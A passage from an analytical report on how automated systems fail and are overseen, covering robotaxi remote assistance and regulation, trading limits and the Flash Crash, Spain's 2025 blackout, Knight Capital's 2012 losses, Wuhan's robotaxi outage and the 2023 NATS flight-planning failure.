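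Senator Edward J. Markey began an inquiry on 3 February 2026 by sending 14 questions each to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on the findings, shows that none of the companies would disclose how often remote staff intervene. Waymo argued in its letter that the raw number of requests is not material to how well the software performs and that competitors could learn from such data. It also said that requests per mile had fallen over time.

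The report pays a good deal of attention to latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the agent.

| Company | Usual one-way latency | Worst case, where disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 milliseconds | – |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | – |
| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 milliseconds | – |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds to the agent, 80 back | – |
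| Zoox | – | 333 milliseconds |

Aurora and Tesla provided neither figure. The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. According to the report, no research or federal standard sets a similar threshold for remote assistance.

Cars in San Francisco stood at junctions for minutes, so latency was almost certainly not the main problem. Replacing a 250-millisecond connection with a 150-millisecond one would save only a tenth of a second each way. To judge the risk of another backlog, it would be much more useful to know how often requests arrive, how long agents take to answer them and how many agents are on duty, but the companies kept most of that information to themselves. At the March hearing, Waymo also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to operating vehicles or to say when it would increase its capacity.

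The inquiry did raise a serious doubt about the quality of the remote agents' answers. The companies assured Markey that their software would not follow dangerous advice, but his office points to a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that the software's check can fail. It also gives Waymo, which assesses agents on both correctness and handling time, a reason not to solve the backlog simply by pressing them to answer faster.

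### Waymo's fixes

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had made two changes aimed at the surge. An internal alert now goes off when requests about failed signals suddenly increase, so staff can respond sooner. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more information so they request fewer confirmations.

The second change is probably the more important. In the invented example, removing 60% of the requests would cut the rate from 200 a minute to 80 and prevent a backlog. But the change does this by letting cars make decisions that Waymo once thought a person should confirm. Police were directing traffic by hand at some San Francisco junctions that night, so a car that correctly expects a dark signal still has to recognise an officer in the road. Whether the change makes the streets safer depends on how often the confirmations prevented a mistake, and Waymo has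 not published that figure.

Neither change would help much with a different shared problem, such as an earthquake that blocks streets across the city or a mobile network failure that prevents cars from contacting agents. More general measures include extra training for hotline staff, a system for handling the most urgent problems first, and incident managers available around the clock.

Zoox's letter describes another approach, in which the company monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, will reduce the number of robotaxis available, call in more staff or transfer work to another centre. This links the number of cars in service to the company's capacity to help them, whatever caused the surge. It works best if the company acts early, while the cars can still get out of the way. As a last resort, Tesla's staff can take over a stuck car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour.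 That could clear a junction without waiting for a recovery team, but each car needs one person's full attention.

### What the city asked for

Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission needed to address in its current rulemaking. The city disagreed. It asked for state rules requiring robotaxi companies to:

- write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, and update them as the fleets grow
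- consult local agencies about those plans
- test the plans with the agencies in exercises, on the road where necessary
- give local authorities the number, duration and location of stoppages on request.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether the blackout exposed a particular fault, which Waymo has largely fixed, or a broader risk. The city has the better case. The hotline had already failed in June 2025 without a blackout of this size, and San Francisco has good reason to plan for earthquakes. An exercise would also produce evidence that normal operation can't, such as how many calls get through when 30 dispatchers call the hotline within a few minutes.

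Its request for data on stoppages is also reasonable. Waymo may have a fair commercial reason to keep its request rates secret, since they could reveal how quickly its software is improving, but that reason is much weaker for the time and place of a stop on a public road, which anyone there can see.

### What California has decided since

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless cars may use the state's roads, approved new rules on 28 April 2026. Companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (Zhou, 2026). Officials can also mark an emergency area electronically, and companies must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes. According to Automotive Fleet, the rules also set licensing and training standards for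 remote staff and require companies to report immobilised vehicles. Since 1 July, companies have also had to maintain a dedicated emergency line and equip driverless cars with a two-way voice link, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

The DMV based part of its rules on a 2024 law, so they are not simply a response to the blackout, but they address much of what went wrong. On Grant Avenue, a dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the city first told companies to avoid the area. Answering within 30 seconds would have been a great improvement. But the staff trying to free the ambulance also needed a recovery team, or an agent who could get the car moving, and the limit on how long officials wait for an answer doesn't cover a car's wait for an agent.

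The CPUC has so far done less about emergency planning. Its proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026), published on 4 September, deals with exemptions, suspended permits, operating areas, airports and purpose-built vehicles. It leaves out the emergency plans that San Francisco wanted the commission to consider early, although the wider proceeding was to remain open.

On 14 August, the commission had approved a large expansion of Waymo's service to the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). Waymo said it would expand gradually. A larger fleet may not need proportionally more agents if each car needs help less often, but a single earthquake or power cut could affect more cars at once. By late October, local officials and ride-hail workers were urging the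 commission to hand control of driverless cars to local leaders, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*.

The DMV has shown it will restrict Waymo when it identifies a specific danger. On 11 November 2026 it barred the company's cars from California's freeways after they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo also paused its freeway service in other states. It said there had been no injuries or collisions in the construction-zone incident near Burlingame. The order did not concern the blackout, and the cars could still use the city streets where they had stopped that night.

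## Limits set in advance

An automatic limit is a boundary that people set in advance and that takes effect without a human decision at the time. A trader who needs 11 seconds to stop a runaway algorithm can't control what it does until then, but her firm can if it decides beforehand what the algorithm must never do and has separate software enforce that decision.

### From one order to a whole grid

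Suppose a fault makes a trading program send 50 buy orders a second, each for $20,000. The orders would normally have to pass several limits before reaching the exchange.

A price collar rejects an order priced too far from the current market price. If a share trades at $100 and the collar is 5%, the software rejects any order to buy above $105 or sell below $95. An order-size limit rejects any single order above a set value, say $1 million. Both are good at catching slips such as a misplaced decimal point, but neither would stop the faulty program, because each of its orders is small and priced close to the market.

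A message throttle caps the number of orders, changes and cancellations a program can send each second. A position limit caps the total the program can hold, however small or slow the orders that build it up. A simple formula shows what these two limits achieve:

exposure = order rate × order size × seconds until stopped.

If a trading program malfunctions and sends fifty $20,000 orders a second, its position grows by $1 million a second and reaches $60 million in a minute. A $5 million position limit takes effect after five seconds, while the trader is still working out what has gone wrong.

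| Limit in force | Position after 60 seconds |
|---|---|
| None | $60 million |
| Price collar of 5% | $60 million |
| Order-size limit of $1 million | $60 million |
| Throttle of 10 orders a second | $12 million |
| Position limit of $5 million | $5 million, reached after 5 seconds |
| Throttle and position limit together | $5 million, reached after 25 seconds |

The firm's loss depends on how far the price moves as well as on its exposure. If the price falls by 1% before the firm can sell, the firm loses $600,000 on a $60 million position and $50,000 on a $5 million one.

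The formula assumes that every order trades and that the software counts each trade at once. If confirmations arrive two seconds late, the position will have reached $7 million by the time the software counts $5 million, so a careful firm also counts orders that have not yet traded. The firm needs a separate limit on losses to catch a faulty program that alternately buys and sells. Such a program might lose $20 on each pair of orders, or $500 a second, while its position stays close to zero, far below the position limit.

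Setting a limit is hard because it has to allow the largest position the firm might deliberately want, so smaller mistakes can get through. Citigroup's new block in London, set at $4 billion, would not by itself stop a mistaken basket worth $3.9 billion.

These limits each apply to one firm or program, whereas a market circuit breaker pauses all trading in a security or a whole market after a large price move.

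On a power grid, protective relays do a similar job for equipment. A relay measures voltage, current or frequency and disconnects a machine or line when the reading stays beyond a set value for a set time. In a presentation on Spain's grid, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2025), an American non-profit, gives typical overvoltage settings for wind and solar plants. On the 400-kilovolt (kV) network, most disconnect after about one second at 444 kV, which is 1.11 times the nominal voltage, and after about 0.2 seconds at 1.2 times the nominal voltage. The delay prevents disconnection during a harmless spike, and it is shorter at higher voltage to protect equipment from more serious damage.

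### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within little more than half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, investigated jointly with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the agencies' report at length in *The Flash Crash*.

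At 2:32 pm, in an already volatile market, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and is traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The selling algorithm followed a written rule rather than a learned policy. It aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

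The 9% rule is less cautious than it looks, because it ties the pace of selling to trading volume, and heavy trading doesn't prove that there are many willing buyers. Fast traders may be passing the same contracts among themselves. If volume rises from 20,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, the program's sales rise from 1,800 to 3,600, even if nobody new wants to hold them.

Fast traders, longer-term buyers and arbitrageurs absorbed the first sales. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling pressure to the share market. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the market was running out of liquidity, the capacity to absorb trades without a large change in price. The remaining buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day.

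Other people's automatic limits then made the fall worse. A stop order tells a broker to sell once the price drops to a chosen level, which protects an investor from a larger loss but adds to the selling. According to CME Group, which owns the exchange, the sale of about 400 contracts through stop orders caused the last 6 points of the fall in five milliseconds.

CME's Stop Logic circuit breaker pauses trading when a chain of stop orders would push the E-mini beyond a 6-point range. At 2:45:28 it paused the market for five seconds, during which traders could enter, change or cancel orders but no trades could execute. An auction then set the reopening price at 1056.75, 0.75 points higher, and the E-mini rose to 1097 within three minutes.

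CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders time to supply the missing liquidity. The timing supports this, though one case can't show that prices would have kept falling without it. An order-size or position limit would probably not have helped, because the fund intended to sell 75,000 contracts, but a minimum price would have made its program wait.

The pause applied only to the E-mini. Many individual shares and exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Some sell orders were matched with "stub quotes", placeholder offers to buy valuable shares for as little as a penny.

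As the markets closed, exchange officials agreed to cancel trades at least 60% away from the earlier price. They cancelled trades in 286 securities, according to the SEC. An investor who had sold at a 55% discount had to accept the loss. Because officials set the limit after the trades took place, nobody trading at 2:50 could have known which trades would stand. CME Group called for uniform standards set in advance.

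### What caused the crash?

The joint report gives the fund's sell program the central role. *The Flash Crash* supports the claim that the program was too large for the market to absorb. Kirilenko and colleagues classify traders who buy and resell within the day as intermediaries. The combined net position of these traders never exceeded 6,000 contracts, about a sixth of what the program had sold by 2:45. The fastest of them traded as they had on the previous three days. They neither caused the selling pressure nor took on enough risk to stop it. But the paper doesn't independently confirm the report, because the regulators based part of their account on an early version of the same research.

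Nanex, a market-data company, argued that the fund never submitted orders that would trade immediately at the prices on offer. If so, its program waited for buyers instead of chasing the price down. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half the program's orders waited for buyers. They also suggested that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down, which would have kept buyers in one market from supporting prices in the other. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found abnormal trading patterns hours before the crash.

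In 2015, American authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his home near London, of contributing to the crash with large sell orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but the plea doesn't establish how much his orders contributed to the crash.

These explanations can each be partly true, but they favour different limits. A price limit on the fund's program would have dealt with one careless seller. If liquidity was already falling for other reasons, a similar crash could have started elsewhere, and the market needed limits that would work no matter who was selling.

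Most of the changes that followed were of the second kind. Exchanges introduced five-minute pauses in individual shares after sudden price moves, and the SEC banned stub quotes. In 2013, moving price bands replaced the pauses. Shares can't trade outside their band, and trading stops if the price stays at its edge. The market-wide American circuit breaker now normally halts trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

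### Do circuit breakers calm markets or hasten selling?

A trading pause can help when buyers are briefly absent, but it can also give people a reason to sell early. Suppose an investor needs cash today and sees the index nearing the level that halts trading. She may sell at once to avoid waiting, and if many investors do the same, they will push the index to that level. Economists call this the magnet effect.

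*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compared a mathematical model of a market with and without a circuit breaker. With the breaker, volatility rose sharply, trading surged and large falls became more likely as prices approached the threshold. The paper's market data fitted these predictions. In the model, a breaker could leave investors better or worse off overall.

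The best-known example is the circuit breaker China introduced in January 2016, which stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both thresholds on both 4 and 7 January, and regulators then suspended the rule. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of shares that hit their own price ceilings during a market collapse. By one measure, the pull of those ceilings was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of the market-wide threshold.

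By contrast, Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, found that trading became less aggressive and volatility declined as prices approached the threshold for a trading interruption. The result held for both published and secret thresholds. Traders can't rush to trade before prices reach a threshold they don't know, so if published thresholds caused such a rush, prices should have behaved differently near the two kinds.

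Research on daily price limits, which forbid trades beyond a set price but don't necessarily halt trading, is also divided. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) found no consensus in earlier work. Studies in Taiwan and South Korea had found a magnet effect, while one on US Treasury bond futures had found that prices tended to reverse. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that trading calmed down near both limits, and more so near the lower one.

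The disagreement exists partly because a breaker's effects are hard to isolate. Prices usually approach a threshold because of bad news, which would make them volatile with or without a breaker. Market-wide halts are also rare, so researchers have few cases to compare.

The case for short pauses in individual securities is fairly good, especially when a mistake triggers them. In a simulation of erroneous orders, *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found price limits and circuit breakers about equally effective when they used the same price range and time window, but warned that this may not hold for an index-wide breaker. Long halts of a whole market carry more risk, particularly when thresholds are close together. In China, once trading resumed after the 5% halt, a further fall of two percentage points would close the market for the day, which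 gave anxious investors a strong reason to sell before that happened.

### How steadying Spain's grid raised its voltage

A market can stop for five seconds and resume, but a power grid has to balance supply and demand continuously. The grid's preset limits can disconnect equipment, but they can't pause the whole system to give people time to think.

At 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The main source is the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators. The panel's 49 members came from grid operators, including those of Spain and Portugal, and regulators, but experts from Austria and Hungary led the work. The panel found many interacting causes and attributed none of them to machine learning. The relays and controls that spread the failure followed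 fixed settings.

Two oscillations, in which power and voltage swung rhythmically, came before the collapse. The first began at 12:03 and lasted about five minutes. In *Iberian blackout*, Bialek (2026) blames it on faulty controls at an unnamed solar plant. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, the grids of Spain and Portugal swung against those of eastern Europe, a pattern engineers already knew well.

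Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed protocol to damp the oscillations. They reduced exports to France, reconnected transmission lines and set a direct-current link between the countries to carry a fixed amount of power. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), says this last step has been highly effective over the years. The oscillations died down, but the measures raised the voltage.

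The reason is reactive power, energy that flows back and forth on an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that produces it pushes voltage up, and equipment that absorbs it pulls voltage down. A transmission line produces reactive power at a nearly constant rate but absorbs it in proportion to the square of the current. If a line produces 100 units and absorbs 100, halving its current reduces the amount it absorbs to 25, leaving a surplus of 75 that pushes voltage up. Cutting exports and spreading the remaining power over more lines both reduced the current in each line.

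### Which controls were manual

Operators still had shunt reactors, large coils that can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. In Spain, a person has to switch them in and out. Operators had disconnected some when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and operators couldn't connect the rest in time.

| Control | How it worked | What happened |
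|---|---|---|
| Shunt reactors | Manual switching | Much of their capacity remained unused |
| Conventional power stations | Automatic adjustment to voltage | Only ten were providing it, and some did less than the rules required |
| Most wind and solar plants | Automatic, in a fixed ratio to output | They absorbed less reactive power whenever their output fell |
| Adjustable transformers | Automatic, with deliberate delays | They reacted slowly |
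| Overvoltage relays | Automatic, often within a second | They disconnected generators |
| Emergency load shedding | Automatic when frequency fell | It disconnected customers but raised the voltage further |

EPRI's technical note *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) reports that operators manually made more than 100 switching actions that affected voltage during the morning. In one ten-minute period they disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed a voltage setting on the direct-current link. EPRI notes that the programs control rooms use to check for new risks typically run every 5 to 15 minutes, so rapid switching can leave operators relying on an out-of-date analysis of the grid.

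The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review, and they have an interest in drawing attention to the grid operator's actions. However, EPRI adapted its list of those actions from ENTSO-E's factual report.

Red Eléctrica maintains that the power stations connected that day were sufficient for voltage control. EPRI replies that the number scheduled for it was the lowest of 2025. The panel's findings put some responsibility on both sides, because several stations failed to deliver the reactive power the rules required, and operators could not see the shortfall in real time, according to pv magazine. In April 2026, Spain's competition and markets regulator opened proceedings against both Red Eléctrica and power companies.

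### Ninety seconds

The voltage began to rise quickly at 12:32:00. Large wind and solar plants were reducing their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). They absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they also absorbed less of it, just when the grid needed them to absorb more. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and ENTSO-E describe what happened next.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
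| 12:32:57 | A relay disconnects a transformer near Granada, and with it 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces begin to disconnect, a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding begins |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
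| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link, the last connection to France, disconnects |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

Only 32 seconds passed between the first relay's action and the blackout. Even the five hypothetical steps of answering one robotaxi's query took 31.

When the Granada transformer disconnected, the nearby 400 kV network was at 417.9 kV, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. That was within the normal European range of 380 to 420 kV. The relay was measuring voltage on the transformer's other side, which connects to the 220 kV network. A grid operator who watched only the 400 kV reading would have seen nothing abnormal.

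Each disconnection removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, so the voltage rose and more relays acted. The loss of generation also lowered the grid's frequency, which triggered load shedding, where customers are cut off to restore the balance between supply and demand. But this removed more equipment that absorbed reactive power and left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose again. The panel found that load shedding worked as designed, but engineers had designed it mainly for a shortage of generation.

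The collapse was also too fast for ENTSO-E's incident classification scale. The scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, but the voltage in Spain stayed above 1.1 times nominal for 16 seconds, according to a chapter of the final report reprinted in *Informe final sobre el apagón* on the blog gruizlegal (2026).

Crews restored power using connections with France and Morocco and power stations that could start without outside electricity. Portugal's transmission grid was fully back at 12:22 am, and Spain's at about 4 am.

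### When protecting one machine endangers the rest

A solar plant's relay protects the plant by disconnecting it from the grid when the voltage is too high. This is the safe choice for the owner, and losing one plant hardly matters to the grid. Many plants disconnecting this way is dangerous, because each disconnection pushes the remaining plants closer to their limits.

Suppose the rules require every plant to stay connected until the voltage reaches 440 kV, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 2 kV. One day the voltage rises to 436 kV. If every relay follows the rules, no plant disconnects. But if one plant's relay is set at 435 kV and another's at 437 kV, the first plant disconnects and raises the voltage to 438 kV. The second then disconnects and raises it to 440 kV, at which point all the other plants disconnect too, even though their relays are set correctly.

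Spain had this problem on a larger scale. At least ten disconnections violated the applicable requirements, according to Digital Substation, and some relays tripped without the required delay. Even correct settings would have left little margin, because Spanish rules allowed the 400 kV network to reach 435 kV at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. A generator might therefore disconnect at a voltage that the grid operator could accept.

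The stop orders in the Flash Crash worked in much the same way. Each protected one investor by selling at a chosen price, but each sale pushed the market closer to the price that would trigger the next investor's order. CME's breaker stopped this chain because it measured the whole E-mini market and halted all sales at once. Load shedding was also meant to protect the whole grid, but it responded to frequency when the main danger was voltage.

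Both failures involved conventional automation, but one relay could still trip another, or one stop order trigger another, if learned models ran the plants or sent the orders. A firm or grid operator therefore has to test limits together as well as one at a time, checking how each limit affects everyone else when it acts and whether that effect would trigger another limit.

The panel's recommendations for Spain largely follow this approach. They include automatic switching for shunt reactors, checks on generators' relay settings, emergency plans that respond to voltage, and wind and solar plants that adjust to the voltage wherever possible. The panel's simulations suggest that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The panel also wants Spain to keep its 400 kV network within the European limit of 420 kV. Since generators have to stay connected up to at least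 435 kV, that would leave a 15 kV margin in which reactors could act before correctly set relays disconnected the generators.

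## Stopping a system, running by hand and restarting

An automatic limit protects only against dangers that someone anticipated. When a system gets past its limits, a person has to stop it, keep the service going by other means and decide when to switch it back on.

### What an emergency stop does

A kill switch is a control that immediately stops a system or cancels all its orders. Its effect depends on who may use it, what it reaches, what happens to actions already under way and what state it leaves the system in.

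Suppose a trading firm runs a program on eight servers, and one server malfunctions. That server has 400 orders waiting at an exchange, has already bought $5 million of shares the firm didn't want, and is sending 50 more orders a second. The risk manager could use any of four controls.

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel all orders | The 400 waiting orders | The faulty server, which sends 50 new orders in the next second |
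| Cut the firm's access to the exchange | All new orders, including good ones | The waiting orders, unless the exchange cancels them when a firm disconnects |
| Isolate the faulty server | New orders from that server | The same fault on any other server that has it |
| Shut everything down | All eight servers | Possibly no working screen on which to see the damage |

None of these controls gets rid of the $5 million of shares. Someone has to sell them, which requires access to the market, so shutting everything down may make it harder for the firm to limit its loss.

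Isolating one server disrupts the business least, but the manager has to know which server is at fault. She can cut off the whole firm's access without knowing that, so this is usually the better first step when losses are growing faster than her staff can diagnose the problem.

The trader monitoring an automated system also needs the authority to stop it. If a faulty system places 50 orders a second, each worth $20,000, a junior trader who spots the fault but spends two minutes looking for a manager with permission to act lets the position grow by another $120 million.

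### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, let a faulty program trade for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The main account is the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. The faults it describes were in conventional code, not machine learning.

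The program was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. Without the counter, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely.

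In late July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on 1 August. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth, orders with the reused setting activated Power Peg. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

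Knight's senior staff saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the software that sent orders. Knight's monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

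Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The previous version contained Power Peg, and orders were still arriving with the setting that activated it, so the repair spread the fault to those seven servers. Going back to the previous version is a common response to a bad update, and it might have worked if the new code had been the problem.

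Knight's loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, stopping the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. The loss may not have grown evenly, because the repair made the fault worse. Knight had also bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, and the final loss depended on what happened to those positions afterwards.

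The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. In one of its trading groups, the firm already automatically shut down certain strategies that exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but it had no such procedure for the router.

Disconnecting the router would have had a cost, because it handled roughly 1% of all trading in listed American shares. But Knight could have estimated that cost in advance and set a rule for when to disconnect it, such as when a position passes a certain size and nobody can explain it within a minute. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets, according to the SEC (2013).

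### When stopping is dangerous

A disconnected trading program can't send more orders, but a car that stops in a fast lane can cause a crash. On 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, in central China. Police received the first reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said the failure had affected at least 100 vehicles, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

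*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes how passenger Lu Guanggu's car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of Wuhan's Third Ring Road. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. Customer service did not answer his calls, and about 30 minutes passed before he received an automated message citing a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded. His trip, which normally takes about 20 minutes, took nearly two hours that evening.

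One other passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within about 15 seconds and got out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that another said the system kept hanging up on emergency calls and that it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service. Police said nobody was hurt, though videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stationary cars.

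Robotaxi engineers plan for a "minimal risk condition", the safest state a car can reach when it can't continue normally. The simplest option is to stop on the spot, because the car doesn't have to find a gap in the next lane or a clear shoulder. That may be acceptable on a quiet street, but on a ring road a driver following at 80 km/h needs roughly 70 metres to react and stop. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars should ideally have been able to pull over to the roadside.

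The number of cars that stop also matters. Traffic can usually get around one stationary car, and a recovery team can reach it. When 100 stop at once, they block roads across the city and all need the same recovery teams. As with the relays on Spain's solar plants, a response that protects one machine can cause serious trouble when many machines respond the same way at once.

### What caused the Wuhan failure?

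The authorities had still not published a detailed finding by early September 2026. The police had given "system failure" as the preliminary cause. On 2 April, an official at the city's transport bureau said an investigation was under way and that the authorities would publish its conclusions. Five months later, FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go still had not disclosed what triggered the failure or what it had changed.

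Zhu thought a breakdown in communication between the cars and the company's central systems was more likely than a fault in the driving software. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary, states as fact that the cars stopped because they lost contact with the cloud. The "network issue" message is consistent with that explanation, but it doesn't show why the connection failed or why the cars stopped in traffic lanes. The cars depend on learned models to drive, but none of these accounts shows that one caused the failure.

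If a lost connection caused the Wuhan failure, adding remote staff would not have helped, because the cars couldn't have contacted them. In San Francisco three months earlier, Waymo's cars could reach its remote staff, but the staff received too many requests to answer promptly.

### China's response

Apollo Go suspended its service throughout Wuhan the next day. In April, China told local governments to tighten safety reviews and stopped issuing new permits for level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves within set areas without anyone ready to take over. The permit suspension prevented other companies from expanding their fleets or starting new tests, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

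The national pause lasted until July. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported on 23 July that China was authorising robotaxis again. *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) reported that the company Momenta had obtained a licence to test them in Shenzhen. By 3 August, passengers could again book Apollo Go cars in three Wuhan districts. FintecDaily describes this as a cautious, partial return that avoided the busiest central roads.

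On 4 August, China announced a mandatory safety standard for autonomous driving, which takes effect on 1 July 2027 (Xinhua, *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, 2026). It covers level 3 vehicles, which need a driver ready to take over, and level 4 vehicles (Chi, *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*, 2026).

*趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*, a self-published commentary (王, 2026), describes a draft completed in June that addressed the apparent weakness in Wuhan. The draft allowed remote assistance but barred cars from depending on it to drive. If the connection or the assistance failed, the car's on-board system had to handle the situation, for example by making a safe stop.

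That principle is sensible, but much depends on what counts as a safe stop. A car that stops in the fast lane has done so without remote help, but not safely. An inspector could test for this by cutting a car's connection on a ring road closed to other traffic and seeing where it stops. Cutting the connection to 100 cars at once would be more realistic, but would probably require a simulator.

### Twenty seconds to stop, six hours to restore

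Some services can't stop when an automated system is unavailable, because people depend on them. They need a fallback, a way to keep running, often by hand. On 28 August 2023, the flight-planning system failed at NATS, the company that controls aircraft flying over the United Kingdom. The failure shows how small a fallback can be compared with the system it replaces. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) gives the findings of a panel that the regulator appointed.

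The software that failed was conventional. It received each flight plan from a European system, worked out which part of the route crossed UK airspace and passed the details to air traffic controllers. At 8:32 am it received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

The European system had added waypoints, the named positions that define a route, to the airline's flight plan. To find where the flight would leave UK airspace, the British software took possible exit points from the expanded plan and checked whether each was also in the original. The first two were not, and it correctly rejected them. The next was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. In the original plan, DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the software calculated that the flight would leave UK airspace long before entering it.

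The main system detected that this was impossible and disconnected itself to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and also disconnected itself. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. The backup's separate power supply, data feed and equipment room gave good protection against broken hardware, but it ran the same software as the main system, so it gave no protection against this error.

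NATS had asked for software that could handle duplicate waypoint names, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, missed that requirement when writing the code. The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans before this combination of circumstances arose, so earlier operation had not revealed the fault.

### Sixty flight plans an hour

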